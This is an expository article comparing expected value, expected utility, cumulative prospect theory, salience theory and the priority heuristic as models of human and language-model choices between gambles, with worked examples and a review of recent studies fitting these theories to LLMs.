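# Prospect theory, expected utility and simple heuristics compared on language model choices between gambles

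## The choices, and how expected value, expected utility and prospect theory predict them

Decision theorists study attitudes to risk through choices between gambles. A gamble, which economists also call a lottery or prospect, is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities, such as 5,000 dollars with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. A sure payment counts as a gamble with one outcome. A researcher can use a person's choices over many pairs of gambles to work out how much average gain that person gives up to avoid risk, and to test whether a single formula accounts for all the choices.

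Expected value (EV), the oldest formula for predicting choices between gambles, averages each gamble's payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility (EU) first uses a curve to convert each payoff into its worth to the chooser, then takes the same weighted average. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms of consistency chooses as though maximizing expected utility. For decades economists treated EU as both the standard of rational choice and a description of what people do. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) argued that EU fails as a description and proposed a replacement, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and distort the probabilities.

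Researchers have recently put the same kind of question to language models. They often summarize the answers by fitting prospect theory and reporting its parameters, describing one model as averse to losses, for example, and another as prone to overweight small probabilities. These descriptions are useful only if prospect theory predicts the choices at least as well as competing theories do. Whether it does depends on which theories are compared, what noise the researcher assumes, which gambles are used, and how the predictions are scored.

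### From answers to choice rates

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) told language models that there were two options with different payoffs and uncertainties, asked for only the letter A or B, and then listed the options. They sent each prompt to each model ten times. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each word is, to 1, so the ten answers could differ. An option's choice rate is the share of valid answers that pick it, so seven As and three Bs give A a choice rate of 0.7. Using fifty repetitions instead of ten changed little.

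They also ran every question with the options in the opposite order, since a language model may favor the first option. Order strongly affected conversational models, which their developers train mainly for dialogue, but hardly affected reasoning models, which learn to work problems out at length.

The set of gambles was small. Ge and colleagues used three basic pairs, each once as gains and once as losses:

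- 100 with probability 0.33, or 96 with probability 0.34
- 5,000 with probability 0.80, or 3,500 for sure
- 7 with probability 0.10, or 4 with probability 0.20

The pairs resemble famous problems from behavioral economics, with the numbers changed so that a language model could not simply repeat a published answer.

Ge and colleagues gave the same pairs of gambles to 360 people. In their data, a choice rate of 0.7 means that 70% of people chose that gamble, though each person might make the same choice every time. For a language model, it means that the same model chose that gamble 70% of the time when given the same question repeatedly.

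Other studies use lists, in which the respondent chooses between one gamble and each of a descending series of sure amounts. The respondent accepts the high amounts and rejects the low ones, and the switch point gives the certainty equivalent, the sure amount judged as good as the gamble. Each choice is still between two options, but the result is a sum of money rather than the choice rate obtained by repeated questioning.

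### Expected value and expected utility

The pair with 5,000 and 3,500, taken as gains, can serve for all three theories. For a gamble that pays $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, expected value is

$$EV = \sum_i p_i x_i .$$

The gamble has an expected value (EV) of 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000, which is more than the sure 3,500, so EV predicts that the agent will choose the gamble. The formula has no adjustable parameters, so it gives the same prediction for every person and language model. Economists call an agent who follows it risk-neutral.

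Expected utility keeps the probabilities as they are and transforms the payoffs:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i), \qquad u(x) = x^{\alpha} \text{ for gains.}$$

The theory allows any increasing function $u$. The power form is a common choice because a single number, the exponent, sets the agent's whole attitude to risk. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) also uses it. An exponent of 1 reduces the theory to EV. If the exponent is below 1, the curve flattens as payoffs grow, so the step from 3,500 to 5,000 adds less utility than a step of the same size lower down, and the agent is risk-averse. If the exponent is above 1, the agent seeks risk.

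What EU predicts for the example therefore depends on the exponent. The gamble wins if

$$0.8 \times 5{,}000^{\alpha} > 3{,}500^{\alpha}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad 0.8 > 0.7^{\alpha},$$

since 3,500 is 0.7 of 5,000. Taking logarithms gives $\alpha > \ln 0.8 / \ln 0.7 \approx 0.63$. An agent with exponent 0.88 takes the gamble (1,439 against 1,315 in units of utility), and one with exponent 0.5 takes the sure amount (56.6 against 59.2). Only the ratio of the two payoffs enters, so under power utility the answer would be the same for 50 and 35 dollars, or for 5 million and 3.5 million.

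We therefore learn little about an EU agent from a single choice. If the agent takes the sure amount, this shows only that its exponent is below 0.63. Estimating the exponent more precisely requires pairs with different thresholds.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Most researchers now fit the version of prospect theory from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). This version, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), differs from EU in how it treats payoffs and probabilities.

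The value function converts payoffs into subjective value. It starts from a reference point, usually zero, and treats the two sides differently:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1, each additional unit gained or lost changes value less than the one before, so the curve favors caution with gains and risk-taking with losses. The multiplier $\lambda$ measures loss aversion. At $\lambda = 2$, losing 100 lowers value twice as much as winning 100 raises it. Some researchers use a separate exponent for losses.

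The weighting function distorts probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman used

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}} ,$$

with one shape parameter $\gamma$ for gains and another, $\delta$, for losses. At $\gamma = 1$ the formula returns $p$ unchanged. Below 1, in the range that matters for human data, the curve lies above the diagonal for small probabilities and below it for moderate and large ones. At $\gamma = 0.61$ a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.055, 0.1 gets 0.19, and 0.8 gets only 0.61. Certainty keeps its full weight of 1, so the step down from a sure thing to an 80% chance costs 0.39 of weight for 0.2 of probability.

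With a single nonzero payoff this is all there is to it. With more payoffs, CPT applies $w$ to cumulative probabilities. Put the gains in order from smallest to largest. The weight of a gain is then

$$\pi_i = w(p_i + \dots + p_n) - w(p_{i+1} + \dots + p_n),$$

the transformed chance of doing at least this well, less the transformed chance of doing strictly better. Losses work the same way, counting from the worst. The value of the whole gamble is the sum of $\pi_i v(x_i)$.

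Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with a die. The player wins the number thrown, in dollars, if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. Each face has probability 1/6, but the higher gains get more weight because of their rank. At $\gamma = 0.61$, the gain of 6 gets a weight of $w(1/6) \approx 0.24$, the gain of 4 gets $w(1/3) - w(1/6) \approx 0.10$, and the gain of 2 gets $w(1/2) - w(1/3) \approx 0.08$.

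The scheme that the 1992 paper replaced weights each outcome's probability separately, which would give each face of a die a weight of about 0.24. The six weights add up to 1.43, so if the faces pay between 95 and 100 dollars, the formula would value the die above a sure 100 dollars, although no face pays more than that. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people spot and discard such options before they start evaluating. The cumulative rule removes the problem because its weights always add up to 1 for gambles with only gains or only losses.

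The parameters that researchers quote as "human" come from the same 1992 paper and are based on a small sample of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three one-hour sessions, the students compared 56 two-outcome gambles with lists of sure amounts. The median estimates were 0.88 for the exponent (for both gains and losses), 2.25 for $\lambda$, 0.61 for $\gamma$ and 0.69 for $\delta$. Tversky and Kahneman warned that fitting particular curves tests those curves as well as the theory, so they put little weight on the estimates and relied mainly on qualitative patterns in the choices.

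Under CPT with these medians, the gamble is worth 0.61 × 5,000^0.88, or about 1,093, and the sure amount is worth 3,500^0.88, or about 1,315. CPT therefore predicts the sure amount, contrary to EV.

| Theory | Exponent | Weighting | Gamble | Sure amount | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV | 1 | none | 4,000 | 3,500 | gamble |
| EU | 0.88 | none | 1,439 | 1,315 | gamble |
| EU | 0.5 | none | 56.6 | 59.2 | sure amount |
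| CPT | 0.88 | $\gamma$ = 0.61 | 1,093 | 1,315 | sure amount |

In the last row, prospect theory predicts the choice of 3,500 dollars because of its probability weighting. With the exponent held at 0.88, the prediction changes to the gamble once $\gamma$ rises above roughly 0.80. With a linear value function and $\gamma = 0.61$, the gamble is worth about 3,037 dollars, which is still less than 3,500. Strong curvature can also produce this choice without probability weighting, as the EU agent with exponent 0.5 shows.

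When the payoffs are losses instead of gains, the predictions swap. EV now predicts choosing the sure loss of 3,500, since the gamble loses 4,000 on average. CPT, with $\lambda = 2.25$ and $\delta = 0.69$, predicts choosing the gamble, which it values at about −2,708, over the sure loss, which it values at about −2,958. Caution over likely gains and risk-taking over likely losses make up half of what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. The other half concerns small probabilities, which people overweight, leading them to gamble on unlikely gains and insure against unlikely losses. Of Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students, 22 showed all four parts.

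Loss aversion does not affect that result, because when every payoff is a loss, $\lambda$ multiplies the values of both options equally and their order stays the same. It can change which option ranks higher only when a pair includes both gains and losses.

### From values to a probability of choice

None of the three theories, as they stand, can produce a choice rate of 0.7. Each calculates two numbers and names the larger. A choice rule bridges the gap by turning the difference in value into a probability, and the usual one is the logit:

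$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta\,(V(A) - V(B))}} .$$

$V$ is the expected value, expected utility or CPT value of an option, depending on the theory. The parameter $\theta$ is the sensitivity. At $\theta = 0$ the agent chooses either option with equal probability. As $\theta$ grows, it chooses the option with the higher $V$ more often, until it almost never picks the other. Models of human choice also need such a rule, because people answer inconsistently. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six gambles in separate sessions, the students' certainty equivalents on the two occasions correlated at only 0.55 on average.

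In the example, the gamble's expected value is 500 higher than the other option's. The predicted rate of choosing the gamble is then 0.62 at a sensitivity of 0.001 and 0.99 at a sensitivity of 0.01. Under CPT with the human medians, the gamble's value is about 222 lower than the other option's, and the predicted rate at a sensitivity of 0.01 is 0.10.

Sensitivities from different theories can't be compared directly, because each theory measures value in its own units. For the EU agent with exponent 0.5, the two options differ by only 2.6, so a sensitivity of 0.01 makes its choice nearly random (a probability of 0.49), while the same sensitivity makes the EV agent's choice almost certain. Ge and colleagues divide all payoffs by the largest one before fitting, which helps account for the size of the stakes, but the exponent still changes the units.

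The logit also makes $\lambda$ matter again in pairs of pure losses. As Ge and colleagues point out, the predicted rate there depends on $\lambda$ and $\theta$ only through their product, so strong loss aversion with low sensitivity can predict the same rate as weak loss aversion with high sensitivity. The logit is one of several possible assumptions about noise, and the choice among them can affect which theory fits best.

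### Expected value and expected utility inside prospect theory

EV and EU are special cases of CPT, which one reaches by fixing parameters:

- With $\gamma = \delta = 1$, every weight equals the stated probability. If $\lambda = 1$ too, what remains is EU with power utility, mirrored for losses.
- With the exponent also at 1, what remains is EV.

If the weights are undistorted but $\lambda$ differs from 1, the formula still averages utilities using the stated probabilities, but the utility function has a kink at zero. Whether this counts as expected utility is partly a matter of taste. The traditional theory applies utility to a person's total wealth, where zero change has no special status, and most researchers who fit these formulas treat the kink as a departure from that theory.

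The label "expected utility" can mislead in the literature on language models. Ge and colleagues use it for a version of prospect theory with the exponent, loss aversion and weighting all fixed at 1 and only the sensitivity free. The utility function in this model is a straight line, so the model is really expected value with noise. A poor fit for it is therefore not evidence against expected utility with a curved utility function.

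Because EV and EU are nested in CPT, a closer fit by CPT to the choices used for fitting is not evidence for distorted probabilities or loss aversion. With the logit added, EV has one free parameter, EU two, and CPT four or more. Given the same choices and the same choice rule, CPT can match the best EU fit by setting its extra parameters to 1, so its own best fit is never worse. It will usually be a little better, because the extra parameters also fit noise. Evidence for these effects has to come from choices not used for fitting, or from a score such as AIC or BIC that penalizes each parameter. Salience theory and the priority heuristic are not special cases of CPT and can fit better or worse than it on any data.

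### What the early studies estimated

In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial systems of the time, ChatGPT-4-Turbo, Claude-3-Opus and Gemini-1.0-pro. They used lists in which each row offers two lotteries and the terms change from row to row. The row where a language model switches from one lottery to the other implies two inequalities that the parameters must satisfy, one for the row before the switch and one for the row after it. They found the parameter intervals that satisfy all the inequalities and took the midpoints. They did this 300 times for each system.

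Their formula resembles the CPT formula above but uses a different weighting curve. Value exponents averaged about 0.40 for ChatGPT, 0.69 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini, and loss aversion averaged 1.5, 6.3 and 2.3, respectively. They concluded that the three systems were broadly like people in being averse to risk and to losses, but to very different degrees.

Jia and colleagues wrote that applying prospect theory to a language model without first checking that it applies risks circular reasoning. They therefore used a formula that reduces to EU when loss aversion and the weighting parameter both equal 1, so the data could in principle favor the simpler theory. But they fitted neither EU nor EV as a rival, and their procedure has no step that could reject prospect theory in favor of either. It also has no choice rule. They treated each run as a separate human subject with fixed preferences,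 so when Claude's loss aversion ranged from 3.0 to 9.2 across runs, they treated the spread as differences in preferences. With a logit model, they would have attributed some or all of it to noise.

The 5,000 or 3,500 pair gives an idea of what a rival might have done. Put the average parameters of the three systems into the formula of Jia and colleagues, and it predicts the sure amount for all three. Now drop the weighting and keep only the exponents. ChatGPT and Gemini, whose exponents lie below 0.63, still come out with the sure amount, and only Claude changes sides. For two systems out of three, this choice would offer no reason to prefer prospect theory to plain EU. (A proper EU fit would estimate the exponents afresh, and might bring Claude back into line as well.)

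In the second study, *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model playing a described person adopts that person's attitude to risk. They gave 400 personas to two small open models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and had them choose between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts, much as Tversky and Kahneman had done with their students. They then estimated prospect-theory parameters from the certainty equivalents, but did not fit any other theory.

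Liu and colleagues did not test EV, but their estimates for OLMo make it the obvious model to compare with CPT. Both exponents and $\lambda$ are within a few percent of 1, and CPT reduces to EV when all three equal 1 and probabilities are weighted linearly. The match is incomplete because the published results omit the weighting parameter. The prompt also stated the gamble's expected value, as Tversky and Kahneman did for their students, so a model could follow EV without calculating it. Because the prompt required exactly one switch from accepting to rejecting and random sampling was turned off, inconsistent answers had little chance to appear and there are no choice rates to model.

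A list can easily fail to separate the theories, as their sample question shows. The gamble pays 200 dollars with probability 0.3 and 100 otherwise, so its expected value is 130. CPT with the median human parameters puts its certainty equivalent at about 131. No sure amount on the list falls between 125.99 and 141.42, so an EV maximizer and an agent with those CPT parameters would fill in the list identically.

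There are also two reasons to doubt the paper's formula. First, it weights the two probabilities separately and not by rank. For this gamble, with $\gamma = 0.61$ and a linear value function, that gives 117 dollars, while the cumulative rule gives 132. Second, as printed, it compares a certainty equivalent in dollars with a subjective value without converting one into the other. With an exponent of 0.88 and undistorted probabilities, the sample gamble has a subjective value of 72 and a certainty equivalent of 129 dollars. Fitting the formula to the answers will tend to raise the exponent to close that gap, so Llama's exponent of 1.22 for gains, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a taste for risk, may result as much from the formula as from the answers.

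The procedure still returned parameters despite all this, as it generally will, because an optimizer finds the values that minimize the error even when the smallest error is large. Suppose a program ignores the payoffs and always answers B. If the sure amount in the example is option B, fitting the program's answers would give an exponent below 0.63, a $\gamma$ below 0.80, or some mixture of the two. All of these describe a risk-averse agent, but the program has no attitude to risk. Swapping the options would reveal this habit, but some habits of language models are harder to detect.

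One safeguard is to check how well prospect theory predicts a language model's choices before interpreting the fitted parameters. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) did this for several language models and found that prospect theory predicted badly for two of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, barely improving on a null model. No stable set of parameters could summarize their choices. This check catches outright failures, but it doesn't identify cases where prospect theory predicts well and expected value would predict just as well with three fewer parameters.

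Fudenberg and colleagues give an example from labor economics. If education predicts wages, that supports the theory that skill determines pay, but another theory might still predict wages better. They also found that CPT captures 95% of the predictable variation in how people valued the lotteries in their data. This high figure is a good reason to include CPT in any comparison, but it comes from human valuations, and even for people it depends on which lotteries the experimenter picks.

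Later work on language models did compare rival theories. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for example, prospect-theory models fitted best for eight of nine language models, although most of the choices largely tracked expected value.

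## Salience theory and the priority heuristic as rivals

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* compared five models of choice: expected value, expected utility, two versions of prospect theory, and a model that derives an option's value from a feeling function fitted to the same participant. The first four belong to one family, each adding a parameter to the one before. Comparing models within that family can show which parameters help, but not whether a theory with a different structure would do better.

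Salience theory and the priority heuristic both came out of research on human choice. Salience theory keeps the weighted average but sets the weights by the contrast between the two options' payoffs. The priority heuristic compares the options on one feature at a time, without averaging, and stops at the first large difference.

### How salience theory sets the weights

CPT weights a payoff by its probability and its rank within its own gamble, regardless of the other option. *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2012) makes the weights depend on the other option too. In this theory, people attend most to the outcomes where the two options differ sharply, and give those outcomes more weight than their probability warrants.

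The calculation starts with a list of states, which are the possible combinations of payoffs. A choice between 5,000 with probability 0.8 and a sure 3,500 has two states, one where the gamble pays (5,000 against 3,500, probability 0.8) and one where it doesn't (0 against 3,500, probability 0.2). When both options are risky and nothing in the problem links them, Bordalo and colleagues assume that people treat the two draws as independent, so a pair of two-outcome gambles has up to four states.

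Each state gets a salience score. The theory allows any score that meets a few conditions, and Bordalo and colleagues illustrate it with

$$\sigma(x, y) = \frac{|x - y|}{|x| + |y| + c} ,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two options' payoffs in that state and $c$ is a small positive constant. Widening the gap between the payoffs raises the score. Adding the same amount to both lowers it, so a gap of 100 stands out more between 0 and 100 than between 2,400 and 2,500. Turning all the gains into losses leaves the ranking of states unchanged. In the example, the state with 0 against 3,500 scores almost 1, and the state with 5,000 against 3,500 scores about 0.18.

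The scores serve only to rank the states, with rank 1 for the most salient. If state $s$ has probability $p_s$ and rank $k_s$, its weight is

$$q_s = \frac{\delta^{k_s}\, p_s}{\sum_r \delta^{k_r}\, p_r} .$$

The discount $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 (it is unrelated to the $\delta$ in CPT's weighting of losses). At $\delta = 1$ the weights equal the probabilities, and with a linear value function the theory reduces to EV. As $\delta$ approaches 0, the most salient state gets nearly all the weight.

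Because the discount does not depend on probability, it proportionally distorts the weights of unlikely states most. With two states and $\delta = 0.7$, a salient state with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.014, which is 42% too high, while one with probability 0.9 gets 0.93, which is only 3% too high. This resembles CPT's overweighting of small probabilities, except that under salience theory an unlikely payoff gains weight only if it stands out against the alternative, and loses weight otherwise.

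In the example the salient state is the one where the gamble pays nothing. With linear value, the chooser takes the gamble if its discounted advantage in one state exceeds its disadvantage in the other:

$$\delta^2 \times 0.8 \times 1{,}500 \;>\; \delta \times 0.2 \times 3{,}500, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta > 0.58 .$$

Bordalo and colleagues use 0.7 as their reference value. This gives the chance of getting nothing a weight of 0.26 instead of 0.2, which lowers the gamble's value from 4,000 to about 3,684. That is still more than the sure amount of 3,500, so salience theory predicts choosing the gamble, whereas CPT with the median human parameters predicts choosing the sure amount.

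The margin is thin, since salience theory also permits a curved value function and, at $\delta = 0.7$, an exponent below about 0.86 reverses the choice. Replacing gains with losses leaves the ranking of the states unchanged, and with linear value and $\delta = 0.7$ the theory predicts accepting the sure loss of 3,500, as EV does.

A classic problem from Kahneman and Tversky offers 4,000 with probability 0.8 or 3,000 for sure, and 80% of people took the sure amount. Salience theory with linear value predicts this choice whenever $\delta$ is below 0.75, which includes $\delta = 0.7$. Ge and colleagues changed the amounts to 5,000 and 3,500, which lowered the threshold to 0.58. At $\delta = 0.7$, salience theory therefore predicts the gamble in the new pair, while CPT still predicts the sure amount.

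### The human evidence for salience

The theory's best evidence concerns the Allais paradox, a long-standing problem for expected utility. Offered 2,400 dollars for sure, or a gamble with a 0.33 chance of 2,500, a 0.66 chance of 2,400 and a 0.01 chance of nothing, most people take the sure 2,400. Both options include a 0.66 chance of 2,400. When that is replaced with a 0.66 chance of nothing, the choice is between a 0.33 chance of 2,500 and a 0.34 chance of 2,400, and most people choose the chance of 2,500. Under expected utility, the shared part cancels out and cannot affect the choice.

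CPT explains the switch by the shape of its weighting function, whereas salience theory explains it by which contrast between payoffs stands out most. In the first problem the most salient state is 0 against 2,400, which makes people cautious if $\delta$ is below 0.73. In the second it is 2,500 against 0, which makes them more willing to take the risk.

The explanations part ways when a single draw decides both options. Bordalo and colleagues showed people a table of joint outcomes, in which the shared payoff visibly fell in the same state for both. Each option had the same payoffs and probabilities as before, so CPT applied to those probabilities predicts the same paradox. Salience theory predicts that the paradox will vanish, because a state where both options pay the same has no salience and drops out of the comparison. About 80% of the choices showed no reversal, and most people were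 cautious both times. (Kahneman and Tversky could reply that people edit out shared outcomes before they evaluate anything, but they left that step informal.)

In another experiment, Bordalo and colleagues asked people to choose between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value, which paid either 20 dollars less than the sure amount or something more than it. They varied the sure amount from 20 to 10,500 dollars and the chance of winning from 0.01 to 0.67, and collected at least 70 answers for each of the 35 combinations. Fewer people gambled as the chance of winning rose, with a large drop around 0.5. CPT's weighting function can also produce this pattern, but CPT has more trouble explaining the effect of the stakes. With a 0.05 chance of winning, 20% of people gambled when the sure amount was 20 dollars, and 65% did when it was 2,100. To match this increase, CPT needs a value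 function far more curved than the usual one, which has an exponent of 0.88.

Salience theory also accounts for preference reversals, in which people choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. CPT gives each gamble a single value, which implies that people will put a higher price on the gamble they choose. In salience theory, a gamble's value depends on what it is compared with. Someone who prices a gamble in isolation compares it with having nothing, which makes a big prize stand out. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with a 0.31 chance of $16 and a 0.97 chance of $4. Among people who chose the safer gamble, the average prices in isolation were $5.20 for the risky gamble and $4.60 for the safe one. When people priced a gamble while comparing the two, the averages were $4.10 for the risky gamble and $4.30 for the safe one.

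Much of this evidence is qualitative. Bordalo and colleagues chose the value of 0.7 to be consistent with some of the same experiments, and they say it is not a formal calibration. Because the weights depend on how the states are ranked, a tiny change in a payoff can swap two ranks and shift the weights abruptly. Bordalo and colleagues note that a smooth version, which discounts by the difference in scores, would avoid this and leave their main results intact.

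Salience theory needs an extra rule for some pairs of gambles. Suppose one die decides two gambles, one paying 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 across its faces and the other 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1. The last face, where the first gamble pays 6 and the second pays 1, stands out and favors the first gamble, even though both offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Bordalo and colleagues assume that people notice the duplication and discard one of the gambles before evaluating. The original prospect theory needed the same kind of repair for dominated options.

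### The priority heuristic, step by step

The theories so far all multiply and add. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, asked whether people's departures from expected utility might come from a short sequence of comparisons with no arithmetic of that kind. For two gambles with two outcomes each and no losses, the sequence is:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the option with the higher minimum.
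2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of those minimum gains. If they differ by at least 0.10, choose the option with the lower probability of its minimum.
3. Otherwise, choose the option with the higher maximum gain.

The priority heuristic rounds the threshold in the first step to the nearest "prominent number" (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on) because people tend to judge amounts in round figures. For losses, it makes the comparisons in the same order but favours the smaller minimum loss, then the higher probability of that loss, then the smaller maximum loss. For gambles with more than two outcomes, it adds a fourth comparison, the probability of the maximum.

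In the example, the minimum gains are 0 and 3,500. They differ by more than 500, a tenth of the largest gain, so the heuristic stops at the first step and selects the sure amount. It never uses the probability of 0.8, so it would make the same choice if the gamble paid 5,000 with probability 0.99.

Brandstätter and colleagues based the order of the priority heuristic's steps partly on earlier research and partly on their own small experiment. They gave 41 students four pairs of gambles. In each pair, the minimum gain was zero, one gamble had a lower probability of paying nothing, and the other had a higher maximum gain. On average, 81% of the students chose the gamble with the lower probability of paying nothing, so the researchers put the probability of the minimum gain second and the maximum gain third.

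They also restricted the heuristic to difficult choices. It does not apply when one gamble is at least as good as the other in every respect, or when the expected values differ by more than a factor of about two, a limit they based on their data. The example, with 4,000 against 3,500, is well within that limit.

### How well the heuristic predicts people

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the theories on four sets of published problems, scoring each theory by how often it predicted the majority choice. The priority heuristic was right on all 14 of Kahneman and Tversky's simple problems, 87% of 90 problems with five outcomes, 89% of 56 problems derived from certainty equivalents, and 85% of 100 randomly generated pairs. Across all 260 problems, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 77% for CPT.

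In these contests, CPT used parameters estimated on other researchers' problems, which guards against fitting noise. When Brandstätter and colleagues gave it parameters fitted to the problems it was predicting, it matched the heuristic on the five-outcome problems (87%) and beat it on the other two sets for which fitted parameters existed (91% and 99%). The contests therefore showed that a rule with no free parameters carries over from one experiment to another better than CPT's fitted parameters do, which is a real merit.

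The priority heuristic makes other predictions that CPT can't. Someone who follows it can prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, yet prefer E to A, and people's majority choices over one well-known set of five gambles form such a cycle. The heuristic also predicts that people take longer to choose when they need more steps. In an experiment with 121 students, the median time for two-outcome gambles was 9.3 seconds when the heuristic stops at the first step and 10.1 seconds when it needs all three. The difference is in the predicted direction but modest, and a theory in which close decisions take longer might predict something similar.

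The priority heuristic predicts choices poorly outside its restricted domain. Given a choice between 88 with probability 0.74 and 19 with probability 0.86, it picks the 19 because that gamble's chance of paying nothing is 0.12 lower. Most people picked the 88. Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on a further 450 problems. It beat every rival by at least 16 percentage points in the quarter of problems where the expected values were closest. In the quarter where they were furthest apart, it did only slightly better than chance, and expected value did about as well as any of the more elaborate theories.

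Another problem for the priority heuristic comes from the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, whose participants chose between two urns of marbles. The first held 85 marbles worth $100 and 15 worth $50, and the second held 95 worth $100 and 5 worth $7. When the description split equal prizes across several colors, 63% chose the second urn, but only 20% did when it merged them. The heuristic picks the first urn in both cases. CPT and salience theory can't explain the reversal either, since both depend only on the total probability of each payoff or combination of payoffs.

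Counting majority choices also ignores the size of the majority. If 70% of people choose an option, a theory that predicts that option gets full credit, even though it doesn't account for the other 30%. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, scored theories on the choice rates themselves, using 48 problems held back from fitting. The priority heuristic had a mean squared error of 0.238, compared with 0.141 for CPT without noise and 0.020 for CPT with noise. Most of CPT's advantage came from predicting rates between 0 and 1, while the heuristic made only all-or-nothing predictions. But the heuristic still did worse than CPT without noise, which also made all-or-nothing predictions.

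*How to study cognitive decision algorithms* tests whether people actually follow the steps of the priority heuristic. It notes that, before the priority heuristic was proposed, strict tests of earlier heuristics had led to a more critical view of their validity and scope.

### Four theories on the same three pairs

All three pairs of gambles that Ge and colleagues used are close enough in expected value for the priority heuristic to apply. The table gives each theory's choice when the payoffs are gains. The CPT choices use the median human parameters, and the salience theory choices assume linear value, independent draws and a discount of 0.7.

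| Pair | EV | CPT | Salience theory | Priority heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 0.33, or 96 at 0.34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000 at 0.80, or 3,500 for sure | 5,000 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| 7 at 0.10, or 4 at 0.20 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The first pair does not help tell the theories apart, but the other two together give each theory a different pattern of answers. In the last pair, salience theory predicts a choice of the 7 because 7 against 0 is the most salient state, but it would predict the 4 if $\delta$ were above about 0.84. The heuristic's prediction there is also fragile, because the chances of getting nothing, 0.90 and 0.80, differ by exactly the threshold.

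Two answers would still not settle much. An expected-utility agent with a power utility function makes the same two choices as the priority heuristic if its exponent is below 0.63, and the same two as salience theory if its exponent is above 1.24. No exponent produces the two choices that CPT predicts.

### Evidence from language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted either salience theory or the priority heuristic to a language model's choices between gambles. Ge and colleagues come closest to testing salience theory, because they describe a model of regret aversion alongside prospect theory. Regret theory, like salience theory, gives more weight to states with large differences in payoff, but it has no counterpart to salience theory's diminishing sensitivity, so a result for one would not carry over to the other.

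There is some reason to test salience theory and the priority heuristic on language models. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model, over gambles with three outcomes, and found that neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory (CPT) reproduced the pattern even roughly. It used fixed CPT parameters close to the human ones, so other values might have fit better. It called for new theories suited to language models but did not test the existing rivals.

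*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that language models' choices and prices disagreed in 48.4% of cases at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. These preference reversals look like a salience effect. The models could compare gambles, since they rarely failed when one was plainly better than the other. Salience theory predicts such reversals and CPT doesn't, but a language model might simply use different routines for pricing and choosing. One way to test this is to repeat what Bordalo and colleagues did with people and ask for the prices while both gambles are in view. If salience theory is right, the reversals should then mostly disappear.

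*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) also found that language models, like people, picked the option with the higher expected value more often when the two options' payoffs rose and fell together than when they moved in opposite directions. Theories that value each option separately do not predict this difference. But the models were learning from feedback over repeated trials, not choosing between stated gambles. In the positively correlated task, the better option never paid less than the other, which makes it easier to identify, regardless of what the chooser attends to.

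There is even less evidence on the priority heuristic. Reasoning models tend to choose the gamble with the higher expected value, so they would take the 5,000 gamble, contrary to the heuristic's first step. That counts against the heuristic as a description of those models, but whether it describes conversational models remains open.

### A test of attention on product choices

The most direct test of an attention-based theory on language models doesn't use gambles. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tests a newer theory by Bordalo, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Giacomo Lanzani. According to this theory, people use context to decide what kind of problem they face, which determines the features they attend to. For example, someone may see a jar of jam in a farm shop as a treat and attend to its quality, but see the same jar in a convenience store as a staple and attend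 to its price.

Sun and colleagues built about 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of everyday products and gave them to 12 language models. Each question came with a neutral statement, a cue toward pleasure (such as having earned a small reward), or a cue toward practicality (such as a routine replacement). There were five types of cue. To measure attention, they varied the premium version's price and description one at a time and estimated how strongly each affected the model's preference. The theory predicts that a cue toward pleasure makes the chooser less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality.

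Like people, every language model chose the premium version more often after a pleasure cue than after a practical one, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. Replacing eight practical-cue examples with eight pleasure-cue examples before a neutral question raised the premium share from 49% to 74%, which fits the theory's account of how people classify a problem.

The attention weights did not reliably shift as predicted. Sun and colleagues could estimate them for ten of the 12 models, each with five types of cue. Both sensitivities shifted as predicted in only 26% of the 50 combinations of model and cue type, and about 25% would have done so if each sensitivity had risen or fallen at random. Both shifted the wrong way in 12%, and only one shifted as predicted in the rest. Letting the models reason at length helped consistently with only one type of cue, a near-explicit instruction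 to think about enjoyment or about practicalities.
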